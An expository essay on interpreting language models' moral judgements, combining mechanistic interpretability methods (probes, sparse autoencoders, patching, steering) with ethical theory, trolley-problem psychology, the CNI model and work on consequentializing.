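# Ethical theory or the model's own features in explaining language models' moral judgements

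## What is being explained, and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and it may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong", or a lower one. An output that rates an act as right, wrong, acceptable or unacceptable is a moral verdict. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, can find parts of a model that push the verdict one way or the other. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) does this for 14 openly available models and opens with the medicine example.

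Finding the parts leaves open how to describe what they do and explain why the model preferred "justified". One could use ethical theory and say that the model weighed a life against a pharmacist's loss, or that it applied a rule against theft and then made an exception. One could use moral psychology and say that a concern for care outweighed a concern for authority. Or the computation may depend on a distinction that neither philosophers nor psychologists have a word for, in which case both descriptions are translations, good or bad. The choice matters because each description predicts something different about the next prompt. If the verdict depends on outcomes, it should shift when the medicine is useless to the child, whereas if it depends mostly on the words "dying child", useless medicine should make little difference.

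Explaining how a model produced a verdict does not settle whether the verdict is right. Someone who thinks the theft permissible and someone who thinks it wrong can fully agree on which components produced "justified". Explaining the verdict also differs from asking whether the model's written reasons are sincere. A chatbot may write that a life matters more than property, but that sentence is also output of the same network. Checking it against the computation behind the verdict requires an account of that computation that does not rely on the model's own report. Liga and colleagues measured only next-word probabilities and did not study free-form judgements or explanations.

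### From the prompt to a verdict

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers, typically a few thousand of them. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every list. The list at one token after one layer is the hidden state at that point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update from layer l to the next as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

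hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + attention(hₗ) + feedforward(hₗ + attention(hₗ))

Because each step adds to the hidden state, researchers can treat the final state as a sum and ask how much each part of the model contributed.

The attention term is a sum over attention heads. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their relevance. In the medicine sentence, the model predicts the answer from the hidden state at the last token, "morally", so heads must copy to that token any information the prediction depends on from "stealing" and "dying child". The feed-forward term comes from neurons, units that process one token at a time.

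After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at "morally" into probabilities for the next word. Comparing only two words is crude, because a model that favours "acceptable" can look undecided between "justified" and "wrong". Liga and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of 14 approving words and subtract those of 14 disapproving ones. They also compare prompts in minimal pairs, two phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. The medicine sentence pairs naturally with "Buying medicine for a dying child is morally". If a model scores 0.15 for stealing and 0.65 for buying, the difference to be explained is 0.50.

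### Reading hidden states and changing them

A hidden state is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction in that space may stand for a concept. The usual recipe for finding one is to subtract averages. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, take a set A of scenarios about one moral concern, care for instance, and a contrast set B. They record the hidden state h at the last token of each scenario and compute

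v = (1/|A|) Σ_{i∈A} hᵢ − (1/|B|) Σ_{j∈B} hⱼ

before scaling v to length one. The product v · h for the medicine sentence then measures how far its hidden state lies towards care. What v stands for depends on B as much as on A. Yu and colleagues fill B with scenarios about the other moral concerns for some purposes and with breaches of mere social convention for others. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a fallback for cases without a matched contrast, in which B is simply the whole dataset.

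A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's hidden states. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) defines it as a function from a model's internal activity to a distribution over labels. One could label a few thousand sentences by whether the act described breaks a moral rule, train the probe on their hidden states, and then apply it to the medicine sentence. High accuracy on new sentences would show that the hidden states contain information about the label, but not that later parts of the model depend on it.

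With directions and probes, the researcher picks the category in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a second network that learns, without concept labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors, its features, out of a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the i-th feature, fᵢ(h) is its strength on this prompt and b is a constant. According to Zhang and colleagues, a dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total of the strengths, and the second penalty drives most strengths to zero. For the medicine sentence, the sum might contain a feature for theft, one for illness and one that responds to the word "morally". Retraining can produce a different dictionary of features.

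Researchers still use human vocabulary to name the features. Yu and colleagues searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated a feature most strongly, had the language model GPT-5.1 describe them, and had people check the descriptions. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) reviews newer methods, including natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, in which an auxiliary model describes a hidden state in sentences. Because those sentences are already in human words, we cannot tell from them alone whether human words fit the hidden state.

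The remaining tools change the computation and measure the effect on the verdict. Activation patching copies one component's activity from one prompt into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on the stealing sentence but replace one attention head's output with that head's output on the buying sentence. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. If the score rises from 0.15 to 0.20, the copied output has closed a tenth of the gap between the two sentences' scores. The effects of patching heads one at a time may not add up to the effect of patching them all together.

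Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. If averaging out a few heads shrinks the gap from 0.50 to 0.40, a fifth of the model's preference depended on them. Liga and colleagues averaged out ten heads in each of their models, and the preference for the better version of a pair typically shrank by a fifth to a quarter.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state at a chosen layer and token:

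h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. If v is the care direction, one would add αv at "morally" and check whether "justified" becomes more probable.

### Ethical vocabularies and the model's own distinctions

Normative ethics, the study of how people ought to act and live, has three main families of theory. Consequentialism judges an act by its consequences, deontology by whether it accords with duties or rules, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses. A consequentialist would consider the child's survival and the pharmacist's loss. A deontologist would consider the duty not to steal and perhaps a duty to rescue, and a virtue ethicist would ask whether a compassionate and just person would take the medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), any plausible theory of each kind makes room for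 consequences, rules and virtues, and the theories differ in which of these they treat as basic. So a model is not consequentialist just because its verdict responds to the child's survival, and there is disagreement about what else it would take.

Moral Foundations Theory is a psychological theory of how people make moral judgements, not of how they should. Psychologists led by Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham proposed five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). Some versions add liberty, and a 2023 revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The theory also predicts that care and fairness form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another, and Yu and colleagues looked for this grouping inside models. In the medicine case, care counts in favour of the theft, while fairness to the owner and respect for the law count against it. The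 foundations overlap with the concepts of ethical theory, since the child's death is both a bad consequence and a matter of care. A direction that one researcher labels "care" may therefore pick up much of what another would label "consequences".

A model-native feature is a distinction that a model uses in its computation, whether or not a human word matches it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts, and argue that familiar labels hide the difference. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI model whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. They would label it "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. People can still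 learn such concepts, and Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

For the medicine sentence, one candidate is a distinction between phrases in which someone ends up better off and those in which someone ends up worse off. A theft, a storm and a lost bet would all fall in the second group. A consequentialist would recognise part of this distinction, but it does not depend on whether anyone acted, which a theory of right action must take into account.

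The definition allows a model's distinctions to match human concepts. If one of them closely matches "breaks a promise", then that phrase is a good name for it. The disagreement is about how often such matches occur and how close they have to be.

### Encoding, using and organising

Someone who says that the category "breaks a moral rule" explains the medicine verdict may be making any of three claims, which writers often conflate. The model *encodes* the category if its hidden states contain information about whether an act breaks a rule. It *uses* the category if the verdict depends on that information, so that removing it changes the answer. The category *organises* the computation if the computation is divided along the same lines, with parts or steps that handle rule-breaking as such, in the same way for a theft, a broken promise and a perjury.

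Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish between encoding information and using it, for representations of any kind. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the factory that printed it. Only the information about the streets guides someone navigating by the map. Harding likewise holds that a system represents a property only if it uses the information for its task and can get the property wrong. For example, a model might misrepresent borrowing medicine as stealing it. That mistake would explain a harsh verdict but leave open whether stealing the medicine is wrong.

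Information that a probe can read from a model may have little effect on the model's answers. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on a toy problem, closing nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate from the hidden state how deeply nested each position was (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth on the harder versions of the task), yet removing that information from the hidden state did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points on distant pairs, compared with about one point for blocking a random link. The depth information may still have some use, since further tests suggested that it helps to compute where attention goes. Models can also use information that probes mostly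 miss. In models that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer activity that changes the answer when patched, although probes recover little about the count from it. So if a probe fails to find "breaks a rule" in the medicine sentence, the model may still be using that category.

Steering also does not establish that a model uses a feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined an SAE feature that is active on names a model does not know. Strong steering along it raised the rate at which the model declined to answer questions about such names from 33% to 79%. When they set the feature at the name to a value near the top of its natural range, the rate changed by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A value beyond anything in ordinary prompts changed it by 12 points. Che and Li conclude that the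 feature can control the behaviour while contributing little to it in normal operation. By the same reasoning, if steering along a care direction at a large α turns "wrong" into "justified", this shows only that the verdict is sensitive to steering. To show that the model uses the direction, one would replace the care signal that the medicine sentence produces with the value from a matched sentence without that concern, and find that the verdict changes.

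A claim about organisation is a claim about the model's structure at what Yetman, following the neuroscientist David Marr, describes as the level of the algorithm. In one possible model, some heads pass on how much good the medicine does, other components register the theft, and a later layer combines the two. Replacing the dying child with a child who has a mild cold should then change the signal about benefit but not the signal about theft. In another possible model, every word of the phrase adjusts a single running total of good and bad. The ethical terms correspond to separate parts of the computation only in the first model, but the two models could give the same verdicts on most prompts. A probe might read "good outcome" and "breaks a rule" out of both, and removing either kind of information might weaken the verdict in both.

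Encoding is the least contested of the three claims. Models learn from text in which people argue at length about consequences, duties and loyalty, and a model that did not register such topics would predict that text badly. The dispute is mostly about use and organisation. Liga and colleagues have evidence on all three claims for a broader category, whether a matter is moral at all or one of prudence, manners, taste or evidence:

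| Claim | What Liga and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes | Completing a phrase with "is a matter of" | The most probable of the five standards matched the human annotators' in 81 to 92% of prompts, against 20% by chance |
| Uses | Removing or exchanging the direction that carries the category | The preference on moral pairs fell by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models they tested |
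| Organises | The share of the patching effect that falls on the ten heads found with moral prompts | The same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00 over 14 models) |

These figures suggest that the models encode the moral category well but use it only a little, and that the heads that contribute much to the judgements respond similarly to a theft and a rude remark. The middle row may understate how much the models use the category. Che and Li note that when several components carry the same information, removing it from one of them can leave the behaviour unchanged.

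## Ethical theories as standards and as descriptions of a thought process

Suppose a language model approves of stealing the medicine whenever the theft would save the child, and disapproves whenever the medicine is useless. Calling this model consequentialist could mean that it gives the same verdicts as consequentialism, or that it reaches its verdicts by estimating and comparing outcomes. Philosophers drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to neural networks, to answer an objection to utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

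Critics of utilitarianism objected that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act in advance, and that people who tried would act too late or fool themselves. Eugene Bales replied in *Act-Utilitarianism: Account of Right-Making Characteristics or Decision-Making Procedure?* (1971) that utilitarianism is an account of what makes acts right and leaves open how anyone should decide what to do. Similarly, a treatment can be the best one for a patient even if the doctor picked it from a checklist.

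Peter Railton developed the point in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). In one of his examples, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is feeling low, without calculating whether the fare would do more good as a donation. Juan may still live as well by the consequentialist standard as anyone could, since people who calculate constantly make poor partners and may do less good overall. Consequences matter to his conduct only in that he would change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible. Conversely, someone who constantly calculates consequences but does it badly follows a consequentialist procedure and fails the standard.

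A language model could resemble Juan without having even his standing condition. A developer might believe that a firm rule against theft has the best results, and so train a model to condemn theft. The developer chose the rule for its expected outcomes, but the network need not represent outcomes when it processes the medicine sentence. "Deontological" is ambiguous in the same way, because a model can give verdicts that match a list of duties without having any component that handles duties.

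### Greene's psychological kinds and Kahane's objection

The psychologist Joshua Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), used the names of the two theories for two kinds of mental process. His evidence came largely from trolley problems. In the basic case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of switching the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

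Greene calls a judgement "characteristically consequentialist" if it favours the sort of conclusion that consequentialists can easily justify, such as that saving more lives is better. A "characteristically deontological" judgement favours a conclusion such as that an act is wrong despite its benefits. These labels do not depend on the judge's own philosophy, so Judith Jarvis Thomson, a deontologist, makes a characteristically consequentialist judgement when she approves of diverting the trolley in the switch case.

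So far the labels only sort conclusions. Greene also makes the empirical claim that automatic emotional reactions tend to produce the deontological conclusions, while slower, controlled reasoning about costs and benefits tends to produce the consequentialist ones. He suspects that the philosophical theories grew out of these two ways of thinking, which he calls "psychological natural kinds". If so, philosophers could define deontology correctly by their own standards and still be mistaken about what it is, much as people who define water as a clear liquid could fail to recognise ice as water. Defining the judgements by their conclusions keeps that possibility open. If a judgement had to come from respect for a rule to count as deontological, Greene's hypothesis would be false by definition.

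Critics replied that a person's conclusion shows too little about the judgement behind it. In *Methodological Issues in the Scientific Study of Moral Judgement* (2010), the philosophers Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel argue that researchers often fail to establish what kind of judgement a person has made, for what reason, and from what wider moral outlook. Greene asked whether an act was "appropriate", which could mean permitted or required. The wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. In an earlier study that Kahane and Shackel discuss, 69% of answers to dilemmas like the footbridge called the act wrong, which suggests that 31% thought it permissible, yet only 8% said they would do it. Kahane and Shackel also had five moral philosophers classify Greene's dilemmas. Fewer than half of the dilemmas set consequences against duty. Others involved, for example, self-interest.

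Kahane (2012) argues in *On the Wrong Track* that even if controlled reasoning helps to produce approval of the push, that reasoning need not be utilitarian. A utilitarian would reason that we must maximise well-being, that five lives are worth more than one, and that pushing is therefore required. But when researchers let people choose between "permitted" and "required", nearly all of the minority who approve of pushing call it only permitted. They may have weighed a duty to save people against a duty not to harm and found that the first could override the second. Kahane also cites a brain-imaging study he co-wrote, in which counterintuitive judgements had similar neural correlates whether their content was utilitarian or deontological. On this account, overriding either kind of intuition takes effort.

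Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who accept such sacrifices care more about the greater good. Among 194 participants, those who accepted more sacrifices scored higher on a measure of psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29) and were more lenient about business misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). In a second study, with 283 participants, those who accepted more sacrifices said they would give slightly less of an imagined $100 bonus to charity (−0.12). This link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for psychopathy, and no positive link appeared. These correlations are too weak for us to infer much about any one person, but they count against assuming that whoever approves of the push has a general concern for everyone's welfare. Kahane points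 out in *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015) that rejecting a moral rule is common to utilitarians and egoists.

Greene replied as a co-author of *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018), by Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues. They call a judgement utilitarian because it favours the greater good, whatever the judge's motives or philosophy. They also found that philosophers who identify as consequentialists were especially likely to accept the sacrifices, so the dilemmas do have some connection to the theory. For lay people, they estimated utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately by comparing dilemmas in which harm increases overall welfare with dilemmas in which it does not. When measured this way, antisocial traits were associated with a weaker deontological tendency but not with a stronger utilitarian one.

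The second answer is a good one. Even if callous people approve of the push because they mind harm less, it doesn't follow that everyone who approves is callous. But the first answer uses "utilitarian" to describe an output. This matters for explaining a model's verdicts, because any claim about how a person or model arrived at an output then needs separate evidence.

### Duties rewritten as rankings of outcomes

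One might hope that enough verdicts, over enough cases, would eventually reveal which theory a model follows. Work on "consequentialising" gives a reason to doubt it. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), hold that one can turn theories that look nothing like consequentialism into rankings of outcomes that yield the same verdicts. Applied to the choice of vocabulary, the argument runs as follows:

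1. A duty-based theory determines which of the available acts are permissible in each choice.
2. The outcome of an act can include everything that is true if someone performs it, including that this person stole or broke a promise.
3. We can therefore rank outcomes, separately for each person if necessary, so that the acts the theory permits always lead to the highest-ranked outcomes available.
4. The instruction "bring about an outcome that ranks highest for you" then gives the same verdicts as the original theory in every case.
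5. Verdicts cannot favour one of two theories that agree on all verdicts.
6. So verdicts alone cannot tell us whether to describe a judge in terms of duties or in terms of outcomes.

We can rewrite a strict prohibition on theft as a ranking of outcomes. Every outcome in which I steal the medicine ranks below every outcome in which I do not, even if the child dies when I do not steal it. The resulting theory is peculiar, but it forbids exactly the same acts as the prohibition.

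The argument depends most on premise 3, which Campbell Brown limits in *Consequentialize This* (2011). He argues that if consequentialism means maximising the good, it must satisfy three conditions, and that some moral theories violate each of them. The first is agent-neutrality, which requires everyone to use the same ranking. Suppose exactly one of Ann and Ben will steal, and each has a duty not to steal even if the other then will. Ann must rank the world in which Ben steals above the otherwise identical world in which she does, and Ben must rank them the other way round, so they can't share a ranking. The second condition rules out moral dilemmas in the strict sense, in which every available act is wrong, because a ranking of a few options always has at least one at the top. The third, which Brown calls dominance, requires, roughly, that verdicts in different choice situations be consistent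 with a single ranking.

Dreier and Portmore can answer that each person may have a separate ranking of outcomes. Whether the result counts as "consequentialism" is partly a question of terminology, but the answer affects what an experiment can show. Under Brown's narrower definition, a model's verdicts can at least rule out a consequentialist description. A model is not applying a single ranking of outcomes if it forbids one theft even to prevent another person's otherwise identical theft, whoever the two people are, or if it calls both options in a forced choice wrong. Both patterns are compatible with the wider definition.

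Portmore does not infer that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory, since they may explain the verdicts differently. This possible difference is the reason to look inside a model. But descriptions of hidden states can be rewritten in the same way as theories. If "I stole" can count as part of an outcome, a researcher who finds a direction that responds to theft can report that it represents either a duty or a bad outcome. Someone testing for consequentialism therefore has to define outcomes in advance, for instance as changes in how well people's lives go, and then find cases in which these outcomes change while the relevant duties stay the same.

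Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a vocabulary that makes this easier in *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017). They represent a moral theory by the properties it counts as relevant in a given choice and by a relation that weighs bundles of those properties against one another. Write N(x, K) for the relevant properties that option x has in context K. Then

x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) ≥ N(y, K) for every option y available in K,

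where ≥ means "weighs at least as much as". Consider two theories about the medicine. One counts the child's survival and the pharmacist's financial loss as relevant. The other counts the child's survival and the fact of theft. If both give survival the greater weight, both permit the theft when it would save the child, and both condemn it when the medicine is useless. They come apart if the pharmacist was about to throw the medicine away, because taking it without permission is still theft but costs the pharmacist nothing. If the medicine is also useless, only the second theory objects.

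Dietrich and List treat consequentialism as a restriction on the first component, requiring that the relevant properties belong to the options themselves and not to how an option relates to its context, such as what else was available. They also show that one set of verdicts can have several representations, so their framework still has the problem described in step 5. But it lets someone studying a network ask a more specific question, which is what properties the network picks up from the prompt and how it combines them. These properties can include model-native features that no ethical theory singles out.

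### What a good fit to the CNI model means

Psychologists can estimate how strongly two such properties affect people's answers. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model, in which C measures sensitivity to consequences, N sensitivity to moral norms, and I a general preference for inaction over action. The model addresses two flaws in trolley problems. Approving of pushing one person to save five can reflect either concern for the five or indifference to the one. It can also reflect a readiness to act, because the utilitarian option is nearly always to act.

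Each dilemma comes in four versions. In one set described in *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a hospital director is responsible for a student volunteer who has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give the student a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but would kill the student, so a norm forbids acting. In the other two, the student will die unless the director lets them travel home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus, so a norm requires acting. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

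The model can be drawn as a tree. With probability C the answer follows the balance of benefits and costs. Otherwise, with probability N, it follows the norm. If it follows neither, it is inaction with probability I. Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, write out the resulting chances of action, and subtracting each from one gives the chance of inaction. With C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5:

| Version | Chance of inaction | Value |
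|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)I | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)I | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | C + (1−C)(1−N)I | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | (1−C)(1−N)I | 0.2 |

The tree need not describe a sequence of thoughts, with consequences considered first, then norms, then a default, because other models produce the same four numbers. Liu and Liao do read it as a sequence, and object that people who considered consequences and norms in turn would never feel torn between them. But a tree that puts norms first gives the same numbers, with N = 0.4, C = 1/3 and I = 0.5. So does a model that Liu and Liao propose, in which norms and consequences compete in parallel. In that model, moral considerations determine the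 answer with probability 0.6, the norm prevails in two-thirds of those cases, and the remaining answers split evenly between action and inaction.

The single running total of good and bad described earlier gives all four values without a tree. It starts with a 0.8 chance of inaction, then subtracts 0.2 if benefits exceed costs and 0.4 if a norm requires acting.

The fit reveals so little about process because the equations use three parameters to fit four observed frequencies. That leaves only one prediction to test, which is that a change in the balance of benefits and harms shifts the answers by the same amount under both kinds of norm. In the example, the shift is 0.2 under each. Any process with that property, and with frequencies in the allowed range, fits equally well.

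Gawronski and Ng accept this. The stated aim in the 2017 abstract was to identify the processes behind utilitarian and deontological judgements, but their review treats the parameters only as descriptions of response patterns. They distinguish judgements that conform to a rule from judgements reached by following it, and claim to measure the first. Even the names of the parameters are somewhat conventional. N reflects how the answers respond to an act's immediate effect, such as the student's death, which is itself a consequence. C reflects how they respond to the total effect, including the later deaths of others.

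Baron and Goodwin raise a different doubt in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. Estimating the CNI model's parameters requires a good number of answers that go against both norms and consequences, like those of the 20% who act in the first row of the table. Baron and Goodwin suspect that such answers come from people who read an ambiguous scenario differently, for instance as one in which another norm applies. A trait such as psychopathy might then seem to alter people's sensitivity to norms when it actually alters how they understand the story. The same could happen with a language model that misreads one of the versions.

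The CNI model is descriptive, but its results can still count against theories of process. Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. Psychopathy was associated with lower values on all three parameters, which fits the finding by Greene and his co-authors that when callous people approve of sacrifice, it is not because they care more about outcomes. But people who reflect more were more sensitive to both norms and consequences, and the link with norms was stronger. This is hard to reconcile with Greene's view that deontological judgements come from automatic emotion. Running the same four-way design on a language model could show which changes to a scenario affect the model's verdicts. Finding out how the model computes those verdicts would require the interventions on its components that the next section discusses.

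### Theory labels on what models write

Unlike most participants in these studies, language models can produce pages of reasoning for every verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, classified such reasoning. They wrote 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, and varied the number, age, gender, fitness and social status of the people. More than fifty models answered, sometimes reasoning before they decided and sometimes explaining their decision afterwards.

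Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then matched each text to a list of 16 rationales. Eight are consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the people with the most years ahead of them, and eight are deontological, such as treating everyone equally, protecting the vulnerable or obeying the law. The model's labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of the texts, with an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 accounts for both missed and false labels). A summary score runs from −1 for entirely deontological text to +1 for entirely consequentialist text.

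| | Reasons first, then decides | Decides first, then explains |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the text | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Share of unequal dilemmas in which the model saves the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning before a decision tends to favour deontological principles, while explanations after it shift towards consequentialist ones. The shift is clear, but the claim that earlier reasoning favours deontology is stronger than the averages support, since +0.05 is close to an even balance. Only the dilemmas about gender and social status averaged on the deontological side.

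The second row of the table is more surprising. When the models reasoned first, they wrote less consequentialist text but saved the larger group more often. The link between text and decisions was similarly loose after fine-tuning on human or AI preferences. Twelve versions of one model, each trained on a different preference dataset, had text scores between 0.12 and 0.41, against 0.17 for the original model. Their share of decisions for the larger group was between 0.55 and 0.66, against 0.57 for the original. The version with the most consequentialist text was not the one that saved the larger group most often.

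Part of the mismatch may come from the labels. Models that often appealed to equal treatment, which the list counts as deontological, also tended to save the larger group. These findings are consistent because if every life counts equally, five count for more than one, which is how utilitarians reason. Samway and colleagues note that "save the vulnerable" could express a duty or a judgement about where help does the most good, and they present their classification as a heuristic.

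They also found that every model's text was more deontological when the two groups were the same size than when they were not, and that this difference was larger in more capable models. They take this to mean that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation. But a single fixed policy of always saving more lives, and treating people equally when the numbers are tied, would produce much the same result. A model following it would write about numbers in one kind of dilemma and about equality in the other.

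What can be inferred from the labels depends on whether the model writes the text before or after deciding. Reasoning written before the decision may have influenced it, because the model computes the decision from input that includes that reasoning, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot have. Consistent with this, Samway and colleagues found that the rationales a model used before deciding were more strongly correlated with how often it saved the larger group than those it gave afterwards. However, the correlation is across models, and they do not claim that it shows causation. A model's early hidden states might already encode a preference for one group that produces both the reasoning and the choice.

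One could test whether the written reasoning influences the verdict by replacing "five lives outweigh one" with a sentence about equal dignity and checking whether the verdict changes. If it did, the text would matter to the verdict. But the model would still have computed the verdict from that text in its hidden states, and labelling the text cannot show whether it did so by comparing outcomes, applying a rule or responding to the word "outweigh". Researchers have therefore also trained probes to detect the two theories in the hidden states.

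## When an ethical category explains a computation

A probe that detects "uses a person as a means" in a model's hidden states would show that the model encodes this category. It would not yet show that the category explains the model's verdicts. A toy model, small enough to check by hand, makes it easier to see what else an explanation needs. It reads a description of an act and computes

score = (people saved) − (people harmed) − 5 × (1 if the word "kill" occurs, otherwise 0)

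The toy model classifies the act as acceptable if the score is above 0 and unacceptable otherwise. Diverting a trolley from five people towards one scores 5 − 1 = 4 when the description doesn't use the word "kill". Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley scores 5 − 1 − 5 = −1 when the description does use it. Both results match the answers that most people give.

A researcher who did not know the formula could explain both verdicts with the rule that an act is acceptable if it saves more people than it harms, unless it uses someone as a means. Pushing the man uses him because his body stops the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley does not use the person on the side track, whose presence does nothing to save the five. We can call this explanation the rule account and the formula itself the word account.

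### Five conditions

An account should meet five conditions before anyone says that its categories explain a model's verdicts. The conditions are the same for "duty", "care" and an SAE feature identified only by a number.

| Condition | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the category from hidden states on new wordings | The probe has learned a phrase that happened to go with the label |
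| The probe does much better on the category than on matched control labels | The probe would have succeeded with almost any labels |
| Changing the category inside the model changes the verdict as the account predicts | The model encodes the category but does not use it |
| The category accounts for most of the difference between verdicts | A minor contributor gets the credit |
| The account predicts new cases better than rival accounts of equal complexity | Several descriptions fit the cases studied so far |

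On the two original descriptions, the rule account looks excellent. The toy model's number for the word is 1 for the push and 0 for the diversion, so one can read "uses someone as a means" from it without error. Copying the 0 into the push raises its score from −1 to 4 and turns "unacceptable" into "acceptable". This number also accounts for the whole gap of 5 between the two scores. The trouble starts when the wording changes:

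| Description | Score | Toy model's verdict | Rule account's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting, without "kill" | 4 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Pushing, with "kill" | −1 | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Pushing, without "kill" | 4 | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Diverting, with "kill" | −1 | unacceptable | acceptable |

The toy model's verdict on the push changes to approval when the push is described without one particular word, which refutes the rule account. (Some probes for ethical theories have failed on paraphrases in a similar way.) The rule account predicts two of the four verdicts, and the word account predicts all four. Each account uses three facts about the description, so the word account's better predictions don't come from greater complexity.

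Patching changed the verdict, which shows that some difference between the two prompts, at that place in the model, affects the verdict. But the prompts differed in the word "kill", the use of a person and physical contact all at once, so the result doesn't show which of these to name as the cause. Finding out requires prompts that vary them separately.

The size of an effect also matters. The diversion that saves five scores 4, while killing a man by pushing him to save only two scores 2 − 1 − 5 = −4. Removing the word's contribution from the push raises its score to 1 and reverses the verdict, but the word accounts for only 5 of the 8 points between the cases, and the number of people saved accounts for the other 3. The share can be far smaller in real models, as it was for the moral category in most of the models that Liga and colleagues tested.

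A small effect from removing a component can understate its role, since another component may do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks because they have many redundant pathways. A researcher who finds a small effect should therefore also remove the component and its suspected duplicates together.

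### Why a probe can succeed without the concept

A probe is itself a trained model, and it may learn its labels in a way that has little to do with the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard test for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

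| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good if judged only on the real tags. But the neural-network probe could have learned nearly any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may simply reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

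To test whether a probe detects breaches of duty, one could assign a random label to each verb in the training prompts, such as "steal", "push" or "lie", and train the probe on those labels. If it learns them about as well as the real ones, it may have simply memorised a label for each verb.

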